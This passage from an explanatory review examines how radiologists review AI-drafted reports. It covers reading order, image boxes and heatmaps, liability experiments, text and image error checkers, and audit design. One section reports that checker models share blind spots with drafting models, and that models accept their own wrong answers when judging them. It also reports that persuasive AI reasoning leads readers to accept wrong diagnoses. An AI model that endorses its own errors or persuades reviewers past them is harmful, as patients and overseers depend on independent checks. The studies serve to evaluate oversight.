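If errors fall, hospitals don't have to give up quality to save time. At the rates Aidoc announced, 10,000 CT scans read with First Read would have 200 fewer clinically important discrepancies, and 10,000 chest X-rays would have 150 fewer. If First Read caused a reduction that large, it would be worth using even if it saved no time.

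## Viewing order, explanations and accountability

Without changing the model, a hospital can hide AI results until the radiologist has read the images, show where on the image each finding lies, or delete the results after the radiologist signs the report. Each of these changes made readers less likely to follow wrong AI results in at least one experiment. The effects were often small, and most of the experiments used flags or ratings instead of full draft reports.

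### Reading the images first

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested viewing order directly. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results alongside each X-ray. The other eight recorded their own findings first, then saw the AI's results and could revise their answers.

Radiologists who saw the AI's flags from the start reported the flagged findings 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who read the X-ray first. The next table covers only findings on which radiologists usually agree, because the correct answer is most reliable for those findings.

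| | AI shown from the start | AI shown after a first reading |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| AI's false findings that the radiologist reported | 41% | 36% |
| AI's omissions that the radiologist also missed | 27% | 25% |

When radiologists read the X-ray before seeing the AI's findings, false findings survived five percentage points less often and omissions two points less often, though both differences could be due to chance. Searching without the AI's influence might have reduced omissions more if the screen hadn't listed all 33 findings for both groups. That list, which a draft doesn't include, may have reminded everyone to look for things the AI hadn't flagged.

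Radiologists who read first also made less use of good advice. They were two points less accurate when the AI was right and four points more accurate when it was wrong. Taken at face value, reading first would reduce the total number of errors only if the AI were wrong on more than a third of points:

> break-even *q* = 2 / (2 + 4) = 1/3

With samples this small, the true break-even point could be very different. But the calculation shows how a hospital with an accurate model could lower the survival rate of draft errors and still end up with more errors overall.

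After seeing the AI's results, the eight radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that had differed from the AI's. Readers deferred to the AI far more often in the breast study described earlier, in which researchers shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues found that readers followed a wrong rating in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first, and in 33.9% when they saw it after forming their own opinion. Readers may be more willing to accept a rating one step from their own than a finding they have just marked as absent.

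Two experiments outside radiology also give little support to reading first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial of diagnosis, clinicians averaged 85% when they consulted AI first, 82% when they consulted it second, and 75% without it. The difference between the first two could be due to chance. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's ended up agreeing closely with it. But they were all specialists, while half the physicians who saw the AI from the start were residents, so experience could explain part of the difference between the groups.

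### The time it takes to read first

The two groups in Fogliato and colleagues' study both averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. But individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a slowdown of more than a minute per X-ray.

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of lung nodule detection on CT. Consulting AI after a first reading added an average of 78 seconds per case, but the result is compatible with anything from a 58-second decrease to a 213-second increase. The estimate for using AI during the reading is even less precise, so the pooled figures can't show which order is faster.

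If radiologists had to record their findings before seeing the AI draft, the added time would depend partly on how much they had to record. Dictating "right effusion, left upper lobe nodule" takes less than three seconds at 150 words a minute. The drafts at Northwestern saved 18.5 seconds per X-ray, so a short note would leave most of that saving. A full first report would probably eliminate it. If some of the saving came from radiologists searching the images less, reading the images before the draft would remove that part too, but the purpose of reading them first is to restore that search.

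### A box on the image and a result kept on file

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of a visual aid and of keeping a record. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT. Half the patients had lung cancer.

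The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the other three, each X-ray came with the result "normal" or "abnormal," supposedly from a real AI program. In fact, one of the researchers had chosen the results and made 12 of them wrong, labeling four cancers normal and eight healthy patients' X-rays abnormal. The researchers told the radiologists that they would keep the AI results on file in two of these sessions and delete them in the other. In the last session, a box also outlined the suspicious region on every X-ray labeled abnormal.

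The table covers only the 12 X-rays with wrong AI results.

| Session | Cancers missed (AI result "normal") | Unneeded CTs recommended (AI result "abnormal") |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI results did far more harm than either change prevented. Even with the box, radiologists missed more than seven times as many of these cancers as they did without AI.

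The fall in missed cancers from 33.0% to 20.7% (*p* = 0.04) is surprising because the AI result for those X-rays was "normal," so none of them had a box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved the radiologists effort, which left them more attention for X-rays without one. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already seen every X-ray three times, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement.

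Bernstein and colleagues varied the order of the "kept" and "deleted" sessions, which makes that comparison fairer. Radiologists recommended unneeded CTs more often when they believed the AI result would stay on file (86.0% vs. 80.5%, *p* = 0.03). They also missed more cancers, though that difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.13). The analysis included only five radiologists, because a sixth had doubted the cover story. In each session, each radiologist read eight X-rays of healthy patients with an "abnormal" result, so the 5.5-point difference amounts to about two of 40 decisions.

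A drafting tool could use boxes to link each sentence to a place on the image, whereas the highlighting in Acosta's experiment marked words in the draft. Boxes might help most with misplaced findings. If the draft reported a left effusion and the box appeared on the right side of the chest, the radiologist could see the contradiction immediately. A box can't show where an omitted nodule is, because the draft has no sentence about it to link to the image.

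### When explanations help and when they persuade

A larger experiment compared boxes with another kind of explanation. Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood, Paul Yi and colleagues gave each of 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, according to RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024). A "local" explanation put a box around the suspicious area, while a "global" one showed similar images from previous cases.

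| | Local explanation | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' accuracy when the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Physicians' accuracy when the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The difference when the AI was wrong could easily be due to chance. The AI was right in three-quarters of cases, so overall accuracy was about 75.5% with boxes, compared with 70.5% with similar images. But physicians spent less time considering advice that came with a box, and they accepted wrong advice faster.

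These physicians all looked at the X-ray before seeing the advice, yet they were right only about a quarter of the time when the AI was wrong. A first look may offer little protection if the reader doesn't commit to an answer. The cases might also have been hard without AI, but the study had no unaided group for comparison.

Heatmaps, which color the areas of an image that most influenced the AI, gave better results in Pesapane's breast study. The share of wrong ratings that readers followed fell from 36.1% to 17.8% when the AI came first, and from 33.9% to 17.2% when it came second. Among the least experienced readers, who improved most, it fell from 41.7% to 20.0% with the AI first. The benefit was smaller in the statistical model, for which AuntMinnieEurope reports adjusted odds ratios of 0.56 and 0.61. These would correspond to a fall from about 35% to 24%. The session with heatmaps also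 came last, as in Bernstein's experiment.

The way the researchers created the errors may have made the heatmaps unusually helpful. They changed the AI's rating after it had analyzed the mammogram, so the heatmap probably still reflected the original analysis. A reader could then notice that a raised rating didn't fit a faint heatmap. When a model itself mistakes a blood vessel for a nodule, its heatmap will probably highlight the vessel, which makes the mistake look better supported.

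Written reasons can be persuasive in the same way. Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital scored the quality of the reasons language models gave for their diagnoses of chest images. Better reasons made readers less likely to reject a correct diagnosis (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71), according to AuntMinnie. An odds ratio of 1.71 would raise the chance of accepting a wrong diagnosis from 30% to 42%. In one case, the AI wrongly diagnosed a synovial sarcoma and gave a detailed description of the mass in support. Four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. The mass was actually a solitary fibrous tumor, which is usually much less aggressive.

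Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong diagnoses (odds ratio 0.54). The result on giving reasons agrees with Kayser's finding that texts misled doctors most when they combined accurate statements with a wrong suggestion. Asking a drafting model to justify each finding could therefore make its false findings harder to reject, unless the radiologist can check the justification against the image.

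### Reviewing a report with the model's reasoning

*Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes ARIVE, a model whose reasoning is designed to be easy to check. ARIVE examines regions of a chest X-ray one at a time and interprets each before it writes the report. The reviewer can read these steps and see which region each one refers to.

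One radiologist reviewed 100 ARIVE reports against the X-rays and judged that eight contained clinically significant errors. Two weeks later, the radiologist reviewed them again with the reasoning available and flagged the same eight plus three more. The median time per report rose from 24.5 to 42.5 seconds.

The three extra reports are weak evidence that the reasoning helped. If a second review were as likely to drop a flag as to add one, three additions and no losses would happen by chance one time in eight. The radiologist had also seen every case before and spent longer on it the second time, which could reveal further errors even without the reasoning. Nobody else checked whether the flagged errors were real.

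At 18 extra seconds each, 100 reports would take about 30 minutes longer, or ten minutes for each additional report flagged. That may be a reasonable amount of time to spend catching a serious error, but the extra 18 seconds would offset almost all of the 18.5 seconds per X-ray that drafts saved at Northwestern.

A language model compared the reasoning with the reports and found that the reasoning fully supported 95.8% of the reports' statements, so a false statement in a report will usually have a matching false statement in the reasoning. The mismatches may be more useful, because a reviewer could notice omissions from the reports by comparing the two texts. The reasoning contained 23 findings that the reports left out, including five of pneumonia.

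### How jurors judge a missed finding

Radiologists may also worry about how a court would view a disagreement with AI. Grayson Baird, Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people a short description of a lawsuit against a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the plaintiff (the patient or the patient's family).

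| What participants read about AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain bleed case, a correct AI flag raised the share of participants siding with the plaintiff by 16.6 percentage points (*p* = 0.01). Telling participants that half of the AI's flags were false removed this increase, but helped the radiologist much less in the cancer case. Bernstein told Brown University that people often fall into the "trap of thinking that AI is magic."

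These cases all involve a missed abnormality, not a false finding that the radiologist kept, so the experiment can't compare the legal risks of the two errors. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) tests a closer case, in which a chemotherapy dose harms a cancer patient. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, American participants rated the doctor's decision 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness if the doctor followed the advice and 4.74 if the doctor rejected it. German physicians gave 6.03 and 5.31. Their views matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts.

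When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, decisions to follow or reject its advice received similar ratings. Agreeing with AI therefore isn't a complete defense, though disagreeing can look worse.

### Why a radiologist might keep a doubtful finding

Suppose a draft reports a faint nodule that the radiologist thinks is probably a blood vessel. Keeping it may lead to an unnecessary CT, which costs the patient money and worry but rarely leads to a lawsuit. Deleting it could have serious consequences if it turns out to be cancer. Let *K* be the cost to the radiologist of keeping a false finding and *D* the cost of deleting a real one. A radiologist who considered only these costs would delete the finding when:

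> chance that the finding is real < *K* / (*K* + *D*)

If *D* is 19 times *K* (an invented ratio), the radiologist would delete the nodule only if the chance that it was real was below 5%. The share of mock jurors who sided with the plaintiff over the brain bleed rose from 56.3% to 72.9%, and increasing *D* by the same proportion lowers this threshold to 3.9%. The jurors' reaction alone would therefore change few decisions. A stored draft might also raise *D* further by making patients more likely to sue or hospitals more likely to settle. The mock-jury experiments can't measure those effects because they begin with a lawsuit.

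Baird told Penn State that contradicting AI is risky for radiologists because a disagreement that proves wrong "will be used against you." Baird also said that patients bear the cost of the resulting extra tests. The higher rate of unneeded CTs in Bernstein's "kept" session fits this explanation, but those radiologists faced no legal risk, so they may have worried more about looking wrong.

Radiologists do reject some AI findings. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) reports that they agreed with 97% of negative AI results for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung's arteries, but only 84% of positive ones. Liability evidently doesn't make them accept every positive AI result, though they might reject more if they weren't liable.

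If hospitals made radiologists more willing to delete AI findings, some of the deleted findings would be real. AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* describes how Northwell Health in New York had experts settle disagreements between radiologists and an AI tool that detects embolisms. When the tool had flagged an embolism and the radiologist had rejected it, the tool was right 37% of the time. Northwell corrected reports by addendum where necessary, so wrongly rejected embolisms were less likely to go unnoticed there.

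### A record of the first reading

Reading the images before seeing the AI result may also reduce a radiologist's legal risk when disagreeing with the AI. In a 2026 experiment by Bernstein, Baird and colleagues, 282 participants judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, 74.7% sided with the plaintiff, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI result, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). The lower figure is close to the 56.3% in the earlier experiment's group without AI.

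The participants may have given the radiologist credit for looking twice, forming an independent opinion, or both. The experiment can't separate these reasons, because the radiologist who read first also read twice. Online participants also don't hear expert witnesses or deliberate together, as jurors do.

To benefit in a real lawsuit from having read the images before the AI's draft, a radiologist would probably need proof, such as a short note saved before the draft appeared. The note could also hurt the radiologist. If it mentioned a nodule in the left upper lung, and the radiologist left the nodule out of the report after reading a draft that didn't mention it, the patient's lawyer could show that the radiologist had been right before seeing the AI's text. Radiologists who feared this might write vaguer notes, or keep a nodule in the report because it was already in the note.

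Deleting unedited drafts would remove one source of legal pressure but make it much harder to measure how many of the AI's errors survive review. A hospital could instead keep the drafts and record the tool's error rates, which helped the radiologist in the mock-jury experiments. Those rates would have to come from the hospital's own cases and be separated by type of finding, because a tool that is usually right about effusions may often be wrong about nodules.

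## Automated checks before and after signing

Software can search a report for errors that the radiologist missed, but most of its alarms are false when errors are rare. To detect an invented finding that is consistent with the rest of the report, the software must read the images as well as the text, and it can still miss the finding if it makes the same mistake as the model that wrote the draft.

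### What each kind of checker can detect

A text checker looks for contradictions, left-right mix-ups and missing statements within a report. An image checker compares the report with a separate reading of the images.

The invented draft from the first section put a right-sided effusion on the left in both the findings and the impression. If the radiologist corrects the side in the findings but forgets the impression, a text checker can flag the mismatch. Such slips are likely when a radiologist edits a draft, because most findings appear twice.

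A text checker would miss the draft's false pneumonia, as would a human proofreader. The same sentences would be correct for a patient who did have pneumonia in the right middle lobe. Because the wording is identical, the checker must give both reports the same result, which will be wrong for one of them.

In *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026) built a test on this principle. They paired each report with two sets of scores from an image classifier, one that agreed with the report and one that didn't. A checker that ignored the scores could get only half the pairs right. Their checker, a small language model that reads the report and the scores, got 98.5% right, while a set of keyword rules got 80.5%. These figures measure agreement with the classifier, which may itself be wrong about the patient.

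In an earlier version of the test, Cheng and colleagues planted errors in the report text, and a model given only the report scored well. Planted errors can therefore leave clues in the text that a drafting model's own errors may not leave.

### Text checkers on real reports

In an experiment by Gertz and colleagues, GPT-4 caught planted errors about as often as radiologists did, but half of the reports contained an error. Four later groups ran text checkers on real reports with no planted errors.

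| Checker | Reports | Flagged | Alarms that reviewers confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 and GPT-4 (RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports*) | 55,339 | 1.1% | 49.5% by both reviewers, 81.5% by at least one |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Shen and colleagues) | 800 | 25.9% | 56.5% |
| OpenAI's o3 in three steps (Kim, Lee and colleagues) | 1,000 | 8.8% | 15.9% |
| Four-part system (Hartsock, Lam and colleagues) | 638 | 14.1% | 27 mismatches confirmed, 5 rejected |

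Yifan Peng's team at Weill Cornell Medicine trained Llama 3 further on reports with four types of error, such as left swapped for right or a "no" missing from the impression. This raised the model's F1 score on test reports from 0.538 to 0.780. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are right. On real chest X-ray reports, the team kept only the 606 alarms that GPT-4 also raised. Two radiologists checked 200 of these and disagreed with each other about 64, so the false-alarm rate depends heavily on who judges.

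Shen's high confirmation rate is probably due more to how many of the reports contained errors than to the checker's accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 read emergency reports before their final review, and at least 14.6% of them contained an error. It also raised false alarms on 11% of the reports, compared with 5% in the same team's planted-error test. If only 2% of the reports had contained errors, and the checker had caught 84% of those errors as it did in the planted-error test, only about 12% of its alarms would have been real.

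In *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce false alarms. With a single prompt, o3 flagged about 190 of 1,000 reports, of which 12 contained a real error. The team then had a cheaper model strip out headers and clinical history, and had o3 reconsider each suspected error in a separate step. Flagged reports fell to 88, of which 14 contained a real error. At a minute per flagged report, a reviewer would spend about six minutes for each error found, down from 16. Just over half of the remaining false alarms that the team examined were about acceptable wording.

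Hartsock, Lam and colleagues (2026) describe a four-part system in *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance*. Three parts sort sentences by organ, and the fourth checks CT reports. The system flagged 90 reports, 80 of them for a mismatch between or within sections. In one false alarm, it treated a research coordinator's name as the patient's and flagged the anatomy as inconsistent with the patient's sex.

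None of these tests shows what share of real errors the checkers missed. Hartsock's reviewers, for example, examined only four unflagged reports. All four checkers used older language models, and newer models should raise fewer false alarms.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 2% of reports contain an error. A checker flags 85% of those (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of the others (its specificity). For 10,000 reports, the results would be:

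| | Reports | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an error | 200 | 170 | 30 |
| Without an error | 9,800 | 490 | 9,310 |
| All | 10,000 | 660 | 9,340 |

The share of alarms that are real is:

> 170 / (170 + 490) ≈ 26%

Catching every error would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 29%, because the 490 false alarms would remain. Raising specificity to 99% would cut the false alarms to 98 and raise that share to 63%.

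A radiologist who signs 100 reports a day would see between six and seven alarms, fewer than two of them real. Each false alarm interrupts the next case and leads the radiologist to expect more false alarms. If the radiologist came to dismiss 30% of the real alarms (an invented figure), the checker would lead to 119 corrections instead of 170. A radiologist can also change a correct sentence because of a false alarm. If this happened with 5% of the false alarms, it would add about 25 errors.

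A larger share of a checker's alarms is real when it runs before review, because errors are more common in drafts than in reviewed reports. With the same checker, 65% of alarms would be real if 10% of drafts contained an error, but only 8% if review had already reduced the error rate to 0.5%. However, when drafts are checked first, radiologists may assume that a draft without alarms is safe. In the mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers missed many more of the cancers that AI had left unmarked.

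A hospital could instead run the check when the radiologist presses "sign." The radiologist would already have read the images, and a correction would not need an addendum. Speed could be an obstacle, since Hartsock's checker took 25 seconds per CT report, which is longer than radiologists spend reading many chest X-rays.

### Two hospitals and 25,104 chest X-rays

Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, tested an image checker on reports that radiologists at two Dutch hospitals had already signed. The software, made by Oxipit, analyzed each X-ray, extracted the findings from the report and checked whether the report had left out any of seven kinds of abnormality.

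| Step | Reports remaining |
|---|---|
| X-rays checked | 25,104 |
| Software disagreed with the report | 5,289 (21.1%) |
| Outside radiologist judged a relevant finding missed | 47 |
| Hospital's own radiologist agreed | 35 |

Radiologists confirmed one relevant miss for every 151 alarms. The 35 misses were 25 nodules or masses, six small pneumothoraces and four consolidations (areas of lung filled with fluid or other material). One nodule was in a woman with ovarian cancer whose X-ray the radiologist had reported as normal. A CT scan confirmed the nodule, which proved to be a metastasis.

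The outside radiologist, whom Oxipit employed, dismissed most alarms almost instantly and reviewed all 5,289 in less than five hours. That is under nine minutes per confirmed miss, which is little time to spend finding a possible cancer. But the average review took about three seconds, fewer than one alarm in 100 was real, and people tend to overlook rare findings. Nobody rechecked the 5,242 alarms the radiologist rejected, so the true number of misses could be higher than 35.

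Vague wording in the reports caused some false alarms. In a sample of flagged reports, 17.8% used phrases such as "known extensive disease," from which the software couldn't extract specific findings. AI drafts usually name each finding, so they might cause fewer such alarms. The software also had no earlier X-rays for comparison, and three of the 12 findings the hospitals rejected were old and unchanged.

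A narrower check can be far more precise. Topff and colleagues cite a study by Cavallo and colleagues in which software checked emergency CT scans only for unreported lung nodules larger than 6 mm. It flagged 50 of 19,246 scans, and 34 of the reports on those 50 scans received an addendum. A hospital could use such a check for the few omissions that matter most, but it would miss every other kind.

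Oxipit's software looked only for missing findings, so it would not have flagged the invented pneumonia. Other checkers look for false statements in AI-written reports. *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports* (Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues, 2025) describes one trained on real findings and altered ones, including findings moved to the wrong place, so it could also help with misplaced findings. *CheXPoT* (2026) describes a system that removes findings the image doesn't appear to support. It raised the share of correct findings in one model's reports from 19.2% to 46.8%.

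### When the drafter and the checker share a blind spot

An image checker helps only if it correctly reads images that the drafting model misread. A model that missed a faint nodule will often miss it again, because neither the image nor the model's training has changed. A different model may fail too if it learned from the same images and reports. If the radiologists who wrote those reports often overlooked nodules behind the heart, both models could have learned to call such images normal.

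No published study appears to have measured this overlap for full draft reports. The closest evidence is *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which had six small models answer questions about medical images and then judge the answers. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. When they also judged one another's mistakes, every model was more likely to accept an error if it had made the error itself, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. Such ratios would raise a 50% chance of acceptance to roughly 70% to 90%.

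Even when a model answered the question again without seeing its wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79.0% of the time. If a checker repeated a draft's omissions that often, it would flag only 21 of every 100 omissions, even if it performed well on X-rays in general. Jin and colleagues had more success when the model tested one specific visual difference between two possible answers. Larger models might also do better. However, answering a question about an image is a narrower task than producing a report.

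Buying the checker from another company gives only limited protection, because different companies' tools can miss many of the same nodules. *Lung nodule detection and potential impact on guideline-based management* (Jöbstl, Luger and colleagues, 2026) compared three companies' nodule detectors on the same 740 CT scans. Of the nodules that needed attention, 102 were missed by at least one tool. The study counted only nodules that at least one tool had found, and nobody searched the scans for nodules that all three had missed. The tools missed 30, 69 and 54 nodules, 153 in total, so 51 of the 102 must have been missed by two tools. If the misses had been unrelated, a simple calculation suggests that two tools would have missed the same nodule in only about 16 cases.

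Models can also make the same errors on images from a new hospital. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) reports that two models' answers contradicted nearly every positive label in one public dataset. One of them, MedGemma, did not report a single finding as present in 21,862 judgments. If one model had drafted reports for those X-rays and the other had checked them, the check would have missed almost every omission.

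However, models' errors can be correlated partly because some types of question are harder for most models. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) found that the errors of six models on chest X-rays had an average correlation of 0.46, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Nearly all the models failed far more often on open questions than on yes-or-no ones. The correlations appear to pool all the questions, and if they do, part of the overlap comes from the type of question rather than the images.

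Wang and Li also tried voting among the six models. When they kept every finding that any model reported, the rate of invented findings was 32.9% and the rate of omissions was 12.4%. When they kept only findings that at least three models reported, invented findings fell to 5.4%, but omissions rose to 53.0%. Voting is therefore a poor way to decide what a draft should leave out, though a finding that only one model reports could still prompt a radiologist to look again.

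A checker should probably read the images before it receives the report. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a later analysis of 58 cases from the *From Tool to Teammate* trial. The AI's answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second and 3% when it answered first. In *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (2025), the best of several older models detected 35.0% of mismatches between a clinical text and an image. A model given both the images and the report may rely mainly on the report it is supposed to check.

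A hospital that stores its AI drafts can measure how often a proposed checker misses the same findings as the drafting model. It would run the checker on images where a panel has confirmed that the draft omitted a finding, then compare the checker's detection rate with its usual sensitivity for those findings. The sample should include omissions that radiologists also missed, since those are the ones a checker needs to catch.

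### Auditing drafts and signed reports

To measure how often errors survive, a hospital needs to store each draft beside the signed report, with the model version, any alarms and the radiologist's response to them. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) also proposes recording where each piece of drafted text came from, such as an AI model or a confirmed measurement. Software like *RadMatch* can then compare the draft and signed report finding by finding. Radiologists who audited its decisions on 60 studies confirmed 98.5% of its matches.

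Someone still has to establish what the images show. Drafts that radiologists signed unedited are a good place to start, because every error in them survived review. The hospital would pick a random sample of these and have other radiologists read the images without seeing the draft, the signed report or any automated alarms. Choosing only reports that a checker had flagged would leave out errors that the drafter and the checker both make.

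The audit also has to cover edited drafts, since those contain all the errors that radiologists corrected. In an invented example:

| | Drafts | Drafts with an error | Errors left after signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed unedited | 6,000 | 240 | 240 |
| Edited | 4,000 | 560 | 80 |
| All | 10,000 | 800 | 320 |

The survival rate is 320 out of 800, or 40%. If the hospital reread 400 of the unedited reports, it would find about 16 errors and could estimate the 4% error rate in these reports to within about two percentage points. This would take 21 hours at 189 seconds per X-ray, the time Northwestern's radiologists needed without drafts. Rereading would also find errors that nobody had noticed, which a count of addenda would miss.

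An audit of that size is too small to prove that a checker's errors are independent of the drafter's. Amoei and colleagues work through a similar comparison, in which a clinician makes errors in 9.5% of cases and a model in 7.5%. Even if these errors were independent, an audit of 1,000 cases would pass their proposed test only 3% of the time, and one of 20,000 cases 60% of the time. Amoei and colleagues also recommend a new audit after every significant model update, which would be expensive for a hospital whose supplier updates often.

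By planting errors in test cases, a hospital could use fewer readings to measure how often errors survive review. But it can't ethically put a false finding of pneumonia into the draft for a patient who is waiting for treatment. The radiologist might sign it, and a doctor might prescribe antibiotics before anyone intervened. Software could hold back the report and restore the correct text, but that would delay care and could fail.

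Old, anonymized cases would be safer. The hospital could add them to the normal worklist and send the signed reports to a separate file that no treating doctor can open. Evans and colleagues similarly added mammograms to a screening service's routine work. If 20 radiologists each received one test case a week for 50 weeks, the hospital would have 1,000 readings a year, which would take about 52 hours at Northwestern's pace. Test cases could delay a real patient during busy emergency shifts, so the hospital should keep them out of those shifts, although it then couldn't measure the effect of the heaviest workloads.

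Radiologists should know that test cases exist, but not which cases are tests, and should agree to take part. They may check more carefully as a result, so the measured survival rate of errors could be too low. The hospital should keep individual results out of disciplinary decisions. Otherwise, radiologists would have a reason to look for signs that a case was a test, such as a patient with no earlier scans, and save their most careful checking for those cases.
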